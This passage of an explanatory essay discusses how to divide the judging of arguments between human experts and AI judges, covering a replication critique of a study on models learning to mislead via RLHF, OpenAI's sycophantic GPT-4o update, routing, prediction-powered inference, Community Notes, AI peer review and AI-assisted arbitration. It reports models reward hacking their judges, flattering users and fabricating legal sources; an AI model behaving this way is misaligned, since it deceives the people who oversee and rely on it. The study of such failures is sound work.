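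Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results. The code cut the stories so short that the model being trained could not have known the answer to roughly 87% of the questions. The reward models never received the stories, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

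They repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human judges. The cuts can't explain everything, because when they restored the cuts with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall as the reward rose. They also accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead. But the original figures are a poor guide to how much models learn to mislead in ordinary training. The figures better describe a case where neither the writer nor the source of the reward can find out what is true, so the writer can only learn to sound right. Conceptual questions are closer to this case than questions about a story, although a careful judge can still tell a good argument from a bad one on many of them.

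Something similar happened in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The model became markedly more likely to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept such behaviour in check.

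The automatic evaluations before the launch looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for flattery and went ahead because of the users' positive response. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the launch.

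## Dividing the judging between people and machines

A process that includes human judges also needs someone to decide which cases they judge and what happens when their judgments conflict with the other evidence, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed.

### Four reasons for human judges

Those decisions depend on what the people are there for. There are four main reasons to keep human judges, and each calls for a different arrangement:

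| Reason | What people should judge |
|---|---|
| They may be more accurate than the model | The cases where they are likely to do better |
| Their ratings define the standard for the model | A representative sample, as carefully as possible |
| A model in training may learn to exploit a model judge | Fresh random samples throughout the training |
| Somebody has to answer for the decision | Every decision of that kind |

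Better models might judge accurately without people's help, but they would still need human ratings as a standard. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, add that human values change, so a model is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. This matters more for some arguments than for others, because what people want might affect how much the right to choose one's home should count against equality, but it doesn't affect whether Premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument makes a moral claim.

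People can also audit a model judge because they tend to have different weaknesses from the model. A rebuttal that evolved to fool a model may not fool a person, although the experiments on human approval show that people have weaknesses too.

Accountability has little to do with accuracy, and whether it requires a person to look at every case depends mostly on how much harm a single mistake can do. Buhl and colleagues limit their debate proposal to settings where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Student practice debates against a machine fit that description, so checking a sample of the machine's rebuttals is enough. In court, one wrong ruling can ruin the person who loses, so a person needs to look at every case.

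### A second opinion

The simplest arrangement is for an expert to rate an argument and then look at a model's rating. Emery Cooper had models' ratings available when she rechecked her scores for the group test on LMCA, but felt that they added little. This is one person's impression of 2025 models, and she didn't separately recheck her scores without the ratings.

A second opinion from a model also saves no expert time if the expert still rates everything. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for each short text. At 10 minutes each, 1,000 rebuttals take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Discussion takes even more time. If all six raters attended both meetings about the 52 test rebuttals in full, the meetings took about 50 minutes of expert time per rebuttal. A model's rating is therefore more useful for choosing which cases deserve a second look.

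### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way to save more of people's time. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, whose accuracy careful raters had already established sentence by sentence. A model researched each sentence on the web and gave a verdict, up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict, so 30 out of 50 meant 60%. About five ordinary online workers per sentence did the same task without help.

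| Correct verdicts | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |

People were worse than the model overall but better where it was unsure. Using their verdicts for those 280 sentences and the model's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is the share of sentences that went to people times their advantage on them:

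280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it was among the best for these sentences, so the gain on new ones might be a little smaller.

Routing works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which may not be true when it judges arguments. The open models that Ocampo and colleagues tested were much more consistent than accurate, so repeating the question would probably have exposed few of their mistakes. Disagreement between models may be a better signal, and Cooper and colleagues used it to find difficult rebuttals for LMCA. But six leading models all passed the debate reply that argued for the wrong side, so a system that looked for disagreement would not have sent it to a person.

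Routing is also a poor way to audit a judge during training. If a model learns to write a kind of bad rebuttal that the judge always accepts, the judge will appear highly confident, and routing will never send those rebuttals to people.

### What to show the human judge

*Over-reliance* means trusting a model's advice when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues measured it by showing people different parts of the model's output for the uncertain sentences. When the model was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided people. When the model was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people. Also showing them the model's confidence did not prevent this.

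Showing people only search results and quotations from web pages worked best. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the model was right, and did not fall when the model was wrong (64%, compared with 61.5% without help). Showing people two opposing cases, as in a short debate, made no clear difference either way, perhaps because people ignored them.

The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who saw the evidence, compared with 89.3% with unassisted votes from an earlier round. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, because the same people could take part in both rounds. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then, seeing the evidence no longer helped, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

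Giving people evidence without a verdict is harder when they are judging an argument than when they are checking a fact. A quotation from a web page can bear on a fact without settling it, but an explanation of why a rebuttal fails is itself an argument for a low score. Claude Opus 4's claim that Premise 1 "smuggles in" moral content sounds plausible, and a rater who read it first might well have agreed. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), people might at worst always defer to a persuasive assistant, which would remove the benefit of involving them.

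One precaution is to have people record their own rating before they see the model's. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this kind of rule reduced over-reliance. The LMCA experts worked in this order, but people who do so can't save time by starting from a model's draft.

### Correcting the model with a small human sample

Sometimes nobody needs a reliable verdict on each rebuttal. A developer might just want to know how good a model's 10,000 rebuttals are on average. In that case, a few expert ratings can correct a large number of cheap ones:

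1. The model judge rates all 10,000 rebuttals.
2. Experts rate a random sample, without seeing the model's ratings.
3. For each rebuttal in the sample, the developer subtracts the model's rating from the experts'.
4. The developer adds the average of these differences to the model's overall average.

estimate = mean model rating + mean (human rating − model rating)

If the model's average is 0.60 and the experts' ratings are on average 0.15 lower than the model's, the estimate is

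0.60 + (−0.15) = 0.45

Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that it is unbiased for right-or-wrong verdicts. However lenient the model is, the estimates from many random samples average out to what people would have found by judging everything.

The uncertainty has two parts. With n model ratings and m human ones, the standard error is about

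√(s₁² / n + s₂² / m)

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the model's ratings and s₂ that of the differences between human and model ratings. Since n is large, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the second part. Suppose that human and model ratings both have a standard deviation of 0.3, that the differences have one of 0.2, and that experts rate 100 rebuttals. The standard error is then

√(0.3² / 10,000 + 0.2² / 100) ≈ 0.020

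Without the model, the same 100 expert ratings would give 0.030, and reaching 0.020 would take 220 ratings. The model therefore saves 120 ratings, or about 20 hours of expert time at 10 minutes per rating. Rating all 10,000 rebuttals by hand would take most of a working year.

A model that judges badly makes the estimate worse. If human and model ratings vary equally but have a correlation below 0.5, the differences between them vary more than the human ratings do, and the developer would do better to ignore the model. A refinement called PPI++ handles this by multiplying every model rating by a weight between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the data. The weight is close to 0 if the model adds nothing. But this protection is guaranteed only for large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that the basic method can do worse than human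 ratings alone when there are very few human ratings, and the software it presents requires at least 15 of them.

The correction applies only to the average score. The bad Aunt Dahlia rebuttal would keep its 0.9, and subtracting 0.15 from every score would unfairly lower the score of the good one. The sample also has to be random. If experts rate only the cases where the model is unsure, the average difference on those cases can't be used to estimate the difference on the others.

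Developers can also apply the correction to the fresh samples that experts rate during training. Suppose that the judge's average rises from 0.60 to 0.80 during training, while the average difference (expert minus judge) goes from −0.15 to −0.40. The corrected average has fallen from 0.45 to 0.40, so the apparent progress is reward hacking. Reading the sample can also reveal how the model is misleading the judge, provided that the sample includes an example and the experts recognise it. If 5% of the model's rebuttals use a new trick, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^60). For a trick in 1% of rebuttals, the chance is only 45%.

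### Community Notes

The social network X runs Community Notes, a large system in which volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Since September 2025, outside developers and X itself have also been able to use AI models to propose notes, but human ratings still determine which notes everyone sees.

An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings and looks for notes that people who normally disagree find helpful, so a simple majority isn't enough. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to qualify. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argue that the system's legitimacy comes from this process, so it doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the note.

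Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built its largest AI writer. Their paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), reports that in June 2026 the writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed widely, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Of the posts that received a helpful note that month, 42% had no note proposed by a person and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

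The AI writer uses so few ratings because models do much of the judging before people get involved. In the largest of its four feeds of candidate posts, it drafted notes for about 76,800 posts. Other models screened the drafts, and it submitted notes for about 9,000 of the posts. Only human raters can approve a note, and they approved notes for 946 posts. Another model checks the early ratings and can delete a note after only three ratings if it seems bound to fail.

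This protects readers from a model that approves too much, but good notes can disappear without anyone seeing them. Before drafting notes, the system drops posts it considers unlikely to get a helpful one. The largest feed contained 73% of the posts on which people had written a note that raters found helpful, but only 56% were left after this step. The system had therefore dropped about a quarter of these posts from the feed, though some may have come back through another feed.

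AI writers don't always do better than people. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a different AI writer, and 13% of its notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes. But raters rejected a smaller share of its notes as unhelpful (1.1% against 4.1%). Both comparisons are hard to interpret because the AI submitted its notes later and they collected fewer ratings.

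All these results measure approval rather than accuracy. One of the models behind SpaceXAI's writer was trained on data about what raters had found helpful, so it could learn to please them rather than inform them. Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes it harder to succeed by flattering one side, but doesn't filter out mistakes that both sides find plausible.

A debate website could use the same rule for rebuttals. People who disagree about whether an "ought" can follow from an "is" could still agree on the good objection to Aunt Dahlia. The rebuttal about people born without legs would probably fail the rule, because its force depends on what the reader already thinks about freedom. The site would keep arguments that are useful to both sides, but it couldn't conclude that the ones it left out were weak.

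### A machine review for every paper

Peer review is closer to judging arguments. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe how a model examined each paper in stages, including checks of its mathematics and the quality of its experiments, then criticised and revised its own review. The full set of reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations. Every paper also had at least two human reviews, and people made all the decisions.

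Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 questionnaires, rating individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria, and their largest lead was in finding technical errors (0.67 points). But respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more (by 0.38 points) and contained more technical errors (by 0.22). Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

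Only 14% of them said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 56% said it had not. This suggests that over-reliance was not widespread, perhaps because the reviews gave no verdict to copy. The low figure could also mean that people ignored good criticism, or that much of the criticism was too minor to matter. The survey was voluntary and asked for opinions, so it can't show whether the conference accepted better papers as a result.

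### When a person has to answer for the decision

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private judge, the arbitrator, decide it. On April 22, 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitrator's decision in a dispute between an association of care homes and a public health body. Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026) explain in *When AI Hallucinates the Law* that the arbitrator had relied on legal sources that an AI had made up. The court held that by doing so he had "delegated part of his decision-making power".

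The losing side had also argued that the decision got the law on a notice period wrong. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court rejected this and added that a legal error wouldn't have been a reason to annul the decision anyway. So the court would annul a decision because the arbitrator left the reasoning to a machine, but not because the arbitrator made an honest mistake about the law. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, reports that a decision can still stand if the arbitrator used AI only minimally or for secondary tasks.

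The American Arbitration Association offers a service that gives a model a much larger role in construction disputes argued entirely in writing. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the model summarises the case, analyses the main issues and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. Both parties have to agree to use the service. It had produced no decisions by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), but the association now advertises savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time from "early results".

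The parties can correct the model's summaries, but they never see its analysis of the issues or its draft decision, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator reached an independent judgment or just approved the draft. The association could test this by having arbitrators write down a provisional decision before they read the model's, at least in a random sample of cases. If arbitrators often changed their minds after reading the draft but rarely changed the draft, their signatures would be weaker evidence of independent judgment than they appear.
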